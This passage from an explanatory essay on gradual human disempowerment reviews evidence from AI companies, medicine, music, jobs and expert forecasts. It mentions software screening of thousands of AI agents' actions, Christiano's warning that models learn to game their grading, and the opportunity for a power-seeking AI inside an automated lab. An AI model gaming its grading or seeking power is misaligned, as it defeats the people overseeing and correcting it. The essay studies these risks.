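The authors think these findings matter for society because they expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams let AI make their value judgements, a growing share of economic and cultural work could reflect values that those people don't hold. Data on private chats can't test this. The study would also miss much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Harbour's directors understood their situation and acted on sensible priorities, so they weren't disempowered by the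 study's definition, but their company still lost control of its decisions. Low rates of situational disempowerment are therefore only weak evidence against gradual disempowerment.

Most users can take these decisions back by closing the app. That would be harder for users who appeared severely dependent on Claude, as they did in roughly 1 in 2,500 conversations. In about a quarter of conversations with at least moderate dependence, the user lacked other sources of support or had rejected them.

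### Inside AI companies

Companies that build AI have gone unusually far in delegating work to it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* announced in June 2026 that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI. Claude was then writing 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September the figure was over 90 percent, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) adds that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

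These figures don't measure who chooses what to build. Anthropic tried to measure this more directly in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using a scale from Epoch AI (Soni 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

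If the models overrate their own contribution, 26 percent is too high. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog pointed out that shares of this kind can also mislead because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments a month and then lets AI run 300 more that nobody would have had time for. AI now leads 75 percent of the experiments, but people still run the same 100 as before.

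METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI. The pace of progress therefore only roughly doubled, even with 45 times as much code. METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

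Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

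Much of a researcher's job is choosing what to do next. Some evidence suggests that AI could take over these choices about the direction of research, as well as the labour. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

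People have also delegated much of the supervision. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Soni reports that the company screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. Spending ten seconds on each decision would have required about 17,000 full-time staff, so software must have done nearly all the screening.

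Anthropic could still technically reverse this delegation, since it can switch the agents off and employs people who can write code. Doing so alone would hurt its business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Anthropic therefore faces the same problem as Harbour, with much more at stake. It has somewhat more room to slow down than Harbour, because it later chose to delay its next model by at least six weeks. The company also expects its measurements to change if developers coordinate on slowing down.

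### Medicine

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterward. From then on, doctors check only a weekly sample. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications in the state.

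This delegation is easy to reverse. The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, Utah can end the pilot, and plenty of doctors still treat acne. But the state has to notice a problem first, and that gets harder at each stage. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200. A doctor who approves every prescription might catch each mistake before it reaches the patient. If the doctor instead checks only 20 a week, a mistake will turn up about once every ten weeks, and the patient will already have the medicine.

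Taking decisions back also requires doctors who can still make them well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so something else might explain part of the decline. If AI was the cause, the doctors became worse at finding growths within months, even though they had never handed the task over completely.

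### Music

AI-generated music is now very common among new releases, but people rarely play it. The streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (*AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). They make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, meaning that nobody was really listening. If 85 percent are still fraudulent, real listeners choose AI tracks for fewer than one stream in 200.

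AI-generated tracks make up a large share of music uploads but a very small share of listening. Listening is the better guide to cultural influence, because a song can only influence people who hear it. But AI's share of listening is low partly because people at Deezer chose to label AI tracks and keep them out of its recommendations. A service that promoted these tracks might find that people liked them.

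For now, people can easily undo this change. Listeners can filter out AI tracks, and human musicians are still recording. Deezer's policy and the filter both depend on identifying AI music, which could become harder as the music improves. If musicians also found it harder to earn a living, fewer people might learn the trade.

### Jobs

AI's effect on total employment is still small. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs overall that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates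 that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the previous trend.

The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may blame AI rather than admit its mistake. Another may use AI instead of replacing people who leave, which involves no layoffs. Particular occupations can also shrink while the total barely changes. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, finds that call centres worldwide employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023.

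Employers that replace workers with AI can usually still rehire. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later it was recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality. Klarna could change course because many people still knew how to do the work and the AI was worse at it. If AI becomes both better and cheaper, companies will have less reason to rehire people.

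Unemployment is also an incomplete measure of influence. A manager who approves whatever the AI recommends still counts as employed, just as she did when she made the decisions herself. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until shortly before they collapse. The employment figures are good evidence that machines haven't made human labour unnecessary, but they are little help in predicting how soon that might happen.

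### What experts expect

Current figures can't show where things are heading, so researchers have also asked experts for forecasts. In late 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the average to about 16 percent.

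The question combines two different outcomes, extinction and survival without influence. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and no chance that people survive without influence will answer 10 percent, and so will one who believes the reverse. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" is also ambiguous. A researcher who is certain that people will end up rich but powerless might answer 100 percent, or zero if she doesn't think such a life is anything like extinction.

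Wording also affected the results. Grace and colleagues asked another group about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from people's inability to control AI. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, yet the median estimate was twice as high, at 10 percent. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys like this one probably mean very little.

In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano gave separate rough estimates for different outcomes and warned readers not to take the exact numbers seriously. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11 percent. He thought there was a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future irreversibly within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

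The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The groups' estimates of the danger could still be right, but a low estimate deserves less trust if it relied on progress being slow.

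In November 2026 Christiano gave a much more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. "High" could mean anything from 10 percent to well over half, so the remark is hard to compare with his earlier estimate of 22 percent. The three-year timeframe is more striking, because many people used to discuss such risks in terms of decades.

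The numbers on prescriptions, songs and layoffs have little bearing on that warning, because they measure how much people rely on AI, while a takeover depends on what AIs want and can do. The company figures are more relevant, since an AI that wanted power would have an unusual opportunity in a laboratory where tens of thousands of agents write code and help build their successors. Three years would also leave little time for the slower changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as states ceasing to depend on their citizens' taxes.
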